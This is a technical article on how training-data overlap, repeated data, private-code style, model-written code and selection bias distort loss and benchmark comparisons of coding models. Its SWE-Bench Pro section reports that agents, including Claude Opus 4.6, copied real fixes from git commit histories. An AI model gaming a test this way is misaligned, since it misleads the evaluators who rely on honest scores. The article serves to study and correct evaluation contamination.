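The result changes if the model memorises the copied code only at large scale. The table uses the invented curve from the discussion of OpenAI's forecast ($a = 0.2$, $b = -0.1$, $c = 1$) and an overlap of 5%. In the middle column, the loss on seen code is a fifth of the loss on unseen code at every scale. In the last column, the two losses are equal in the small runs, and the loss on seen code is a fifth of the loss on unseen code in the full run.

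| Compute, relative to the full run | No overlap | 5% overlap, same exponent | 5% overlap, memorised only at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000,000 | 2.26 | 2.17 | 2.26 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.80 |
| 1/10,000 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.50 |
| Forecast for the full run | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Actual result | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

In the last column, the full run beats its forecast by 4%, which a careful developer would investigate. But with an overlap of 1%, the result would be 1.19 instead of 1.20, a difference too small to notice on a chart. OpenAI doesn't report the error of its forecast, so its result is only weak evidence against a large overlap of this kind and almost no evidence against a small one.

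The two exponents are likely to differ. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In a typical run, 90% of the tokens were unique and 10% came from a small sample repeated many times. Once a model was large enough, its loss on the repeated sample fell towards zero, much faster than any ordinary scaling law would predict.

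At about the same point, the loss on *new* text got worse than the scaling law predicted. With 122 repeats, the models followed the law closely up to about 100 million parameters and then departed from it. In the worst case, an 800-million-parameter model that saw 0.1% of the data 100 times did nearly as badly on new text as a model with 340 million parameters. The researchers suspect that memorising the sample used up much of the model's capacity. Models trained on Python code behaved similarly, though the curves had somewhat different shapes.

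A leaked codebase would be far less than 10% of the training data, so it wouldn't harm the model like this by itself, but a training set full of duplicated libraries might. That harm would raise the loss on the unseen part of the validation code, while memorisation would lower it on the seen part. These effects could cancel out, so a run could match its forecast loss exactly even though repetition had harmed the model.

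Deliberate repetition has the same effect. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) fits a scaling law to runs that saw all their data once, then uses it to predict the loss of runs that repeated data. The loss was higher than predicted, and the gap grew faster than the number of repeats and was wider for larger models and smaller datasets. Microsoft AI made 2.2 passes through its code on average, so a loss forecast from small one-pass runs would probably be slightly too low.

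The overlap may also grow with compute, because small runs often read fewer tokens. If a leaked file appears once in the training data, a run that reads 1% of the data has a 1% chance of reading that file, so the share $p$ grows as the runs get larger. The full run would then do better than its forecast, as in the last column of the table. Developers could look for this pattern by making the same forecast for code that their engineers wrote after the training cutoff. If the full run beat the forecast on the older code but not on the new code, overlap would be a likely cause.

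### When overlap cancels out

Developers usually care about the difference between two models. For models $A$ and $B$, let $d = L_u - L_s$ be the saving that each gets on seen code. The mixture formula then gives

$$L_A - L_B = (L_{u,A} - L_{u,B}) - (p_A d_A - p_B d_B)$$

The first bracket is the difference a developer wants to measure, and the second is the distortion, which is zero when $p_A d_A = p_B d_B$.

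Two models trained on the same data have the same $p$. If they are also about the same size, $d$ should be similar and the overlap nearly cancels, so a comparison of two optimisers or two network designs is fairly safe. It is less safe for models of different sizes, because the larger one memorises more. In the figures from Lee and colleagues, GROVER-XL beats GROVER-Base by 0.510 nats per token on unique text and by 0.523 on the whole validation set, so the duplicates widened the gap by about 3%. Allamanis found that duplicates inflated his network's accuracy more as he increased its size, and he warns that such comparisons are unfair to models with less capacity. In both cases the larger model was better even without the duplicates, but when two models are close, the extra memorisation could change which one scores higher.

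Overlap can also bias a comparison between two models from the same company if they were trained on different data. Microsoft AI made comparisons like this when it searched for the best data mixture. A mixture with more public code will contain more copies of whatever public code is in the validation set, which makes its loss look better. Microsoft AI deduplicated its loss tests against its training data, which should remove most of this advantage.

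Between developers, nothing guarantees that either $p$ or $d$ is equal. Suppose model $A$ has a loss of 0.250 on unseen code and has seen none of the validation set. Model $B$ has a loss of 0.252 on unseen code but has seen 2% of the set, at a cost of 0.05. Its measured loss is

$$0.98 \times 0.252 + 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.248$$

Model $B$ is 0.8% worse and looks 0.8% better.

Some of the effect of overlap will cancel out even when comparing models from different developers. Every large developer trains on GitHub, so most models have probably been trained on many copies of the most popular libraries. Overlap with less popular code varies more, because developers use different licence filters, deduplication thresholds, cutoff dates and purchased datasets. A newer model may also have been trained on projects that the company published after the older model's data was collected.

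The overlap check may even put the company that owns the validation code at a disadvantage. Microsoft AI could check YOLO against its own training data but not against DeepSeek's or Moonshot's. If YOLO contains some of the public PyTorch code that it builds on, the check may have removed that code from MAI-Base-1's training data while the other developers kept it in theirs. At the illustrative values, copied code making up 2% of YOLO would then be enough to produce DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead of 0.004. Microsoft AI could test this by deleting the PyTorch-derived files from YOLO and scoring the six models again.

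## Comparisons of private and public code

Deleting the public files from YOLO would remove some overlap with the training data, but the loss on YOLO still wouldn't be comparable with the loss on other code. Even a model trained on none of a company's code may have a lower or higher loss on it than on public code, because of how the company writes software.

### Microsoft's closed code and open-source code

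Ahmed, Bird and colleagues (2024), in *Studying LLM Performance on Closed- and Open-source Data*, compared model performance on private and public code. They took functions of up to 400 tokens from Microsoft's largest internal codebases and from popular open-source C# and C++ projects, 10,000 for each language and source. They checked by hand that the Microsoft files were not open source and that Microsoft had not published them. In each function they picked a random token, gave the model everything before it and checked whether its guess was exactly right, then did the same with a random line.

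The table shows how often Code-Davinci-002, an OpenAI model for code with 175 billion parameters, guessed correctly.

| Test | Open source | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| C#, next token | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| C#, next line | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| C++, next token | 71.9% | 64.4% |
| C++, next line | 33.5% | 21.6% |

On C#, the model did equally well on public code and Microsoft's private code, apart from chance differences. On C++, it did much worse on Microsoft's code. The chat model GPT-3.5-Turbo showed a smaller drop in accuracy on C++ tokens, from 62.4% to 58.4%, and completed about 15% of C++ lines exactly on either kind of code.

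These are accuracies, which only roughly indicate loss. A correct guess counts the same whether the model gave the token a probability of 40%, a loss of 1.3 bits, or 99%, a loss of 0.01 bits. The study is good evidence that Microsoft's C++ was harder to predict, but it doesn't show how large the difference was in bits per byte.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the C++ drop mainly to identifiers. Code-Davinci-002 correctly predicted 59.0% of the identifiers in open-source C++ but only 46.2% in Microsoft's. On the remaining tokens, such as keywords and punctuation, its accuracy fell from 79.8% to 73.9%. Identifiers made up about a third of the tokens tested but account for a little over half of the total drop. The researchers suggest that an unfamiliar name also makes the tokens after it harder to predict, which could explain much of the rest.

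They found other signs that Microsoft's C++ was unusual:

- OpenAI's tokenizer split its identifiers into more pieces than those in open-source C++. Function length did not differ.
- They pooled Microsoft's functions with open-source ones and searched the pool for the functions most similar to each Microsoft test function. For C++, 33% of the results came from Microsoft, although Microsoft's functions made up only 4.5% of the pool. For C#, 21% came from Microsoft's 16% of the pool.
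- In a two-dimensional map of embeddings, the centres of the two C++ collections were 4.46 apart and those of the C# collections 0.71 apart. Distances on such maps are unreliable, so this is weaker evidence than the search.

The researchers don't know why Microsoft's C++ differs, but they mention organisational habits, project practices and the age of the code as possible reasons. Microsoft's role in C# may also matter. It created the language and has published large C# projects such as the .NET runtime, so public C# probably follows Microsoft's conventions more closely than public C++ does.

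The study's open-source functions came from the 10,000 most-starred projects, which OpenAI's models had probably trained on, whereas the models had not seen the Microsoft functions. The C++ gap could therefore reflect both the models' difficulty with unfamiliar code and their advantage from having seen the public code. On C#, either that advantage was tiny or Microsoft's code was easy enough to cancel it out.

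### Names, house style and context

According to Ahmed and colleagues, Tu and colleagues found that n-gram models of code, which predict each token from the few before it, did badly if they ignored the names and habits peculiar to each file. Hellendoorn and colleagues later found similar local patterns within directories, packages and whole projects. N-gram models needed special mechanisms to use these patterns, but a modern model picks them up from its context window, so its loss on private code depends on what else is in the window.

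In a hypothetical example, an internal class name occurs ten times in each of 200 files. The model's loss on the name is 25 bits the first time it occurs in the window and 0.5 bits each time after that.

| How the developer scores the 200 files | Total cost of the name |
|---|---|
| Each file on its own | 5,900 bits |
| In blocks of 20 files, with files that use the name grouped together | 1,245 bits |
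| In blocks of 20 files, shuffled so that each block has only one file that uses the name | 5,900 bits |
| All in one window | 1,025 bits |

The model and the code are the same in every row. A 5,000-byte file at 0.25 bits per byte has a total loss of 1,250 bits, so one unfamiliar name adds about 2% to the file's loss, and ten add nearly 20%. Cursor's alphabetical order helps with names that belong to one part of the product, but helps less with tests stored in a separate folder from the code they test.

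Context also lets a model learn a project's coding style. Ahmed and colleagues expect closed-source projects to have more uniform coding practices than open-source ones, which draw contributors from many places. If every file in a repository logs errors the same way, the model has to learn the pattern only once per context window. Uniform code can therefore have a lower loss than varied public code, even if its style is unusual.

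Another experiment in the same study tested the effect of nearby examples by asking models to summarise Microsoft functions, given four similar functions with their comments. For C++, Code-Davinci-002 scored higher on BLEU with examples from 6,643 Microsoft functions (16.7) than with examples from 142,195 open-source ones (14.3). For C#, open-source examples were better, at 24.8 against 22.0. The experiment measured summary quality rather than loss, but the results fit the idea that context from the same company helps most when the company's code is unlike public code.

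Repetition within the repository also lowers the loss. Engineers copy request handlers, database migrations and test set-ups, and a model can predict the second copy with almost no loss if the first is still in its context window. If the copies are too far apart for that, each one adds its full loss, and a passage that occurs 50 times has 50 times the weight of one that occurs once. Deduplicating the validation code against itself fixes the weighting.

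The training format also affects the loss. Microsoft AI pretrained its model on code grouped by repository, then added single-file documents in a later stage, which lowered the loss on tests that score each file alone. Training sequences were 16,384 tokens long in pretraining and up to 262,144 in the final stage. A company that scores several models with one window length and one file format may therefore favour the model whose training matched them. Scoring every model both with and without repository context would show whether that context changes the ranking.

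### Task scores on private code

Most comparisons of public and private code use tasks instead of loss. The best-known is SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark whose copyleft licences AgentSeal's makers found to be a leaky protection. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe how Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, built it. A model gets a repository and a description of a bug or feature, and has to write a patch that passes tests the model can't see. There are 1,865 tasks in three sets:

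| Set | Tasks | Source | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 public repositories with copyleft licences | Everyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other public repositories with copyleft licences | Scale |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases bought from startups | Scale |

Scale publishes scores for the public and commercial sets. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page lists the public scores, and Morph, a company that sells coding models and tools, copied both leaderboards in September 2026. Four models have scores on both sets from the same *harness*, the software that lets a model read files and run commands:

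| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% ± 3.1 | 51.5% ± 5.5 | 10.0 points |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 59.1% ± 3.6 | 43.4% ± 6.0 | 15.7 points |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 55.0% ± 3.6 | 44.7% ± 6.1 | 10.3 points |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% ± 3.6 | 47.1% ± 6.1 | 4.8 points |

Claude Opus 4.6's drop is within the margin of error, while the other models' drops are larger than chance would normally produce. GPT-5.4 ranks second on public code and last of the four on private code. Scale had not scored the newest models from Anthropic or OpenAI on either set.

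For older models, the published gaps between public and commercial scores are misleading. In Scale AI's announcement of *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public set and 14.9% on the commercial set, a drop of 8 points. The public leaderboard now lists GPT-5 at 41.8% with a high reasoning setting, but the commercial leaderboard still lists it at 14.9%, so the drop looks like 27 points. Scale now gives most models up to 250 turns with no spending cap, whereas some earlier runs had a 50-turn limit and a spending cap. Most of the apparent gap therefore seems to come from differences in settings.

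It is also unclear why private tasks are harder. The startup codebases could be less well documented, or have more code in languages that models handle badly. Scale Labs reports that models generally do better on Go and Python than on JavaScript and TypeScript. The held-out set could help separate some of the possible causes because its repositories are public but its tasks are not. If a model did well on the public tasks and badly on the held-out ones, it would probably have an advantage specific to the public tasks. If it did equally well on both and badly on the commercial set, the cause would more likely be the private codebases. Scale has not published the held-out results.

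In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which it considered contaminated. Later that year, it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. OpenAI's investigator agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and five engineers who reviewed each task put the number at 249 (34.1%). Some tests required details that the task description omitted or contradicted. In one case, the description showed one leading space where the test required two.

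Some tests were also too lenient, but by the agents' count these were only 4.1% of the public set. A model that failed all the other broken tasks could score at most about 77%. Yet public scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 89.9% in September 2026 with a different harness. If that run covered all 731 tasks, at least 13 points came from tasks whose tests were too strict or whose descriptions were incomplete or wrong. Models may guess well, and some of these tasks may be less broken than they look, but a model could also pass by knowing the original fix, either from training or from the repository's history.

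According to Morph, the task environments included each project's full git history, and one user found that Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the real fix in 21 of 100 tasks. The harness's maintainers closed the loophole in March 2026. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from commit histories. Scale has not said which leaderboard runs used the fixed version. OpenAI's audit covered only public tasks, so nobody outside Scale knows how many commercial tasks are broken. If a larger share of the commercial tasks are broken, scores on private code would be lower even if the code itself were no different.

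Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, in *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, gave five models the files that engineers had changed to fix a security flaw and asked which methods needed fixing. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one method from the real fix. The test set had 100 flaws from open-source Java projects and 35 from Teamscale, a commercial code-analysis product with 1.7 million lines of code. Precision, the share of reported flaws that were real, averaged 56% on the public code and 34% on Teamscale. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of flaws found, was about 20 points lower on Teamscale.

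All five models did worse on Teamscale than on the public set, and the drop in precision was statistically significant for four. But Teamscale is only one codebase, and its mix of flaws differs from the public set's. The researchers sorted the flaws into injection and access control. Every access-control flaw in the public set was a path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside a permitted folder. Teamscale's access-control flaws were probably more varied, and they made up 25 of its 35 flaws. GPT-4o's F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.45 on access control but rose slightly on injection, where Teamscale had only 10 examples.

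The study also split the public flaws by date to see whether models did better on older ones. The average F1 score was 13 points lower for the 19 flaws recorded from 2023 onwards, but few of the differences were significant, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. The split is also a poor test because most of those 19 flaws were probably public before the earliest training cutoff. The models' cutoffs ran from October 2023 to October 2024, and only one of the flaws had a record from 2024.

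Code with a lower loss can also have lower task scores. A codebase full of near-identical request handlers is easy to predict, but a bug that involves six of its services may be very hard to fix. If a company's code is clear and well tested but has strange names, the names would raise the loss and do little harm to the task score. Both sets of results give reason to doubt that performance on public code carries over to private code, but they don't show whether a particular private codebase should have a higher or lower loss than a public one.

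### Code that models wrote

Models write a growing share of private code, which directly affects the loss. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The share is probably also rising at other companies with their own coding assistants, so a recent snapshot of a private repository may contain more text from models than from people.

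Text from a model should be easier for models to predict, for a reason that follows from the definition of loss. If a writer chooses tokens with probabilities $q$ and the scoring model predicts them with probabilities $p$, the expected loss is

$$H(q) + D(q \,\|\, p)$$

The *entropy* $H(q)$ measures how varied the writer's choices are. The *divergence* $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is the extra loss from the mismatch between the writer's habits and the model's predictions. It is zero when the two are identical, as when a model scores its own output. Coding assistants also tend to choose likely tokens, which lowers the entropy.

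Here is an invented case with three possible next tokens, to which the scoring model gives probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%:

| Writer | How often the writer picks each token | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 40%, 40%, 20% | 1.65 bits |
| The same model, sampling from its own probabilities | 60%, 30%, 10% | 1.30 bits |
| The same model, always taking the likeliest token | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.74 bits |

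The model's predictions are the same in each row, and the loss still falls by more than half. Many detectors of machine-written text use this effect, flagging passages that a language model finds unusually predictable. Dozono and colleagues suggest that code written since 2023 may be closer to what models have learned because assistants helped to write it, but they didn't measure this. OpenAI, Cursor and Microsoft AI don't publish separate losses for human-written and assistant-written code, so the size of the effect on a real private codebase is unknown. It is probably smaller than in the table, because the code usually comes from a post-trained assistant and the loss from a different base model, and because engineers edit the assistant's output.

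Even a modest difference in loss between human-written and model-written code would matter when the proportions of the two change. If human-written code has a loss of 0.30 bits per byte and model-written code 0.20, a codebase that is 10% model-written has an average loss of 0.29. At 90% model-written, the average is 0.21. A company that scored the same model on each year's new code would see the loss fall by 28% over that shift, though the model had not improved.

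Public repositories contain more and more assistant-written code, and some developers train on text that models generated for the purpose. Even if the validation code is frozen, a newer model may therefore predict its assistant-written part much better and its human-written part no better. The average loss would improve, and a reader would likely mistake this for progress at predicting code in general.

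Comparisons between developers can also be unfair. If engineers wrote most of a repository with Claude, a Claude model has an advantage on it, and so does any model trained on Claude's output. This is another possible reason why DeepSeek and Kimi ranked differently on Cursor's and Microsoft AI's private code. Microsoft AI trained on no synthetic text and tried to remove AI-generated content from what it collected, so its model could look worse than its rivals on assistant-written code and relatively better on human code. Its own coding tests include records of people working with earlier models, so they partly measure how well a new model predicts the output of older ones.

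Overlap with training data and model-written code both make the loss artificially low, and it is difficult to avoid both by choosing code by date. Code from before 2021, when GitHub Copilot came out, is almost certainly human-written, but it has had many years to leak, and the libraries in it have had many years to spread. Code from after a model's cutoff is the safest choice for avoiding overlap, but it is also the most likely to be model-written.

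### Choosing with the same validation set

Gradually tuning to a validation set, which Jurafsky and Martin warn about, can also lower the loss, even if the validation code is ordinary and none of it was copied. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, count this as a form of contamination, alongside direct leaks and leaks through synthetic data. They compare choosing a model for its HumanEval score to *p-hacking*, which means running many analyses and reporting the one that worked.

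"On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets" tests 28 models on LBPP, a set of 161 new programming problems. Mistral Large ranked first on HumanEval and fifth on LBPP, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from third to first. Fine-tuning an in-house model on a popular synthetic dataset raised its HumanEval score by 9% and didn't change its LBPP score. The evidence for overfitting by selection is suggestive at best. The new problems are harder, because the problem writers kept only those that a strong internal model couldn't solve. Scores on the two tests still correlated strongly, and the rankings may have changed for other reasons.

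Microsoft AI's search for a data mixture is a clearer example of heavy selection. The company trained several thousand small models with between 760 million and 4 billion active parameters. It then trained models on a few promising mixtures with about 2.8 times as much compute and kept the best mixture.

How much could this flatter the winner? Each mixture's measured loss differs from its true loss on fresh code of the same kind by some amount of luck, because a mixture may happen to suit these particular files. Call the standard deviation of the luck $\sigma$ and the standard deviation of the true differences between mixtures $\tau$. If both follow normal distributions, the best of $K$ mixtures has, on average, a measured loss that is too low by

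$$z_K \, \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}$$

Here $z_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 3.5 for 3,000 mixtures. With an assumed $\sigma$ of 0.1% of the loss:

| True spread between mixtures ($\tau$) | How much selection flatters the winner |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35% |
| 0.1% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 0.035% |

Selecting the candidate with the lowest validation loss biases that loss most when the candidates are nearly tied, because luck then largely decides the winner. When the real differences are large, the winner is usually the best mixture and its measured loss is close to its true loss. A larger validation set also reduces $\sigma$. A few thousand trials on a large body of code are therefore unlikely to produce a gap like MAI-Base-1's 1.5% lead over Kimi K2 by luck alone.

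Selection can also tune a model to the *type* of code in the set, which the formula leaves out. A data mixture chosen on Microsoft's internal projects should suit Microsoft's languages and coding habits. This improves results on Microsoft's own code, including code it hasn't written yet, but may not help with anyone else's. Microsoft AI presents its comparison of six models as an illustration of the suite, so its own model probably benefited from a data mixture chosen partly on the same tests. DeepSeek and Moonshot could not tune their models to those tests.

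Tests on small models can favor the wrong training mixture even when the validation code is clean. Microsoft AI compared a mixture heavy in science and mathematics with one that was about half code. On a held-out science test, small models did better with the science-heavy mixture. With larger models, which had 23 billion active parameters and trained on about 20 trillion tokens, the loss curves crossed midway through training and the code-heavy mixture finished with the lower loss. The company suspects the cause was two sources with many near duplicates and little variety, which helped small models more than larger ones. These sources made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other.

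### Controls

The easiest control is to report the loss with and without vendored and generated files, as suggested earlier. Removing duplicates within the set and stating the file order, window length and number of bytes would let readers judge how much the model could copy from context. These steps require only the code and the same scoring run.

Separating human-written from model-written code takes more work. Some assistants add a note to each commit they help with, and a company that runs its own assistant may have logs of accepted suggestions. These records will be incomplete, because engineers paste code from chat windows and rewrite what an assistant produced. Separate losses for files that predate assistants, recent files with no trace of a model, and the rest would still be useful. If a new model improves only on the last group, it has mostly become better at predicting code written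 by other models.

To tell the effect of unseen code from the effect of private code, a developer can add public code and divide both kinds by the training cutoff. The public files should match the private ones in language, size and type of project. The losses below, in bits per byte, are invented:

| | Written before the cutoff | Written after the cutoff | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public code | 0.230 | 0.260 | 0.030 |
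| Private code | 0.290 | 0.300 | 0.010 |

The left column, which resembles the comparison by Ahmed and colleagues, makes private code look 0.060 harder. But the model had probably trained on much of the older public code. It hasn't seen the newer files, public or private, so the gap of 0.040 between them is a better estimate of how much the company's names and habits raise the loss. The loss on private code rose by only 0.010 from the older files to the newer ones, presumably because programming changed a little, so about 0.020 of the rise on public code is probably due to the model's exposure to the older files.

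If the older private code in this table had a loss of 0.270 instead of 0.290, its rise would be 0.030, the same as for public code. That would suggest a leak, and the developer should look for copies in the training data. This assumes that both kinds of code changed at the same pace. If the company adopted coding assistants faster than the open-source projects did, its newer code would be easier to predict, which could hide a leak. The comparison works best on human-written files, or at least on files with a similar share of model-written code.

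A development team also needs a test set of private code that nobody uses to make development choices. It should consist of whole projects, because random files from the same projects share names with the validation code and would probably show the same overfitting. The team can measure the loss on this set once per finished model and compare it with the loss on the everyday validation set. The two losses will differ from the start because some projects are harder to predict than others, so the sign of overfitting is a gap that widens from one model to the next. Because the team can react to each result, the test set needs new projects from time to time.
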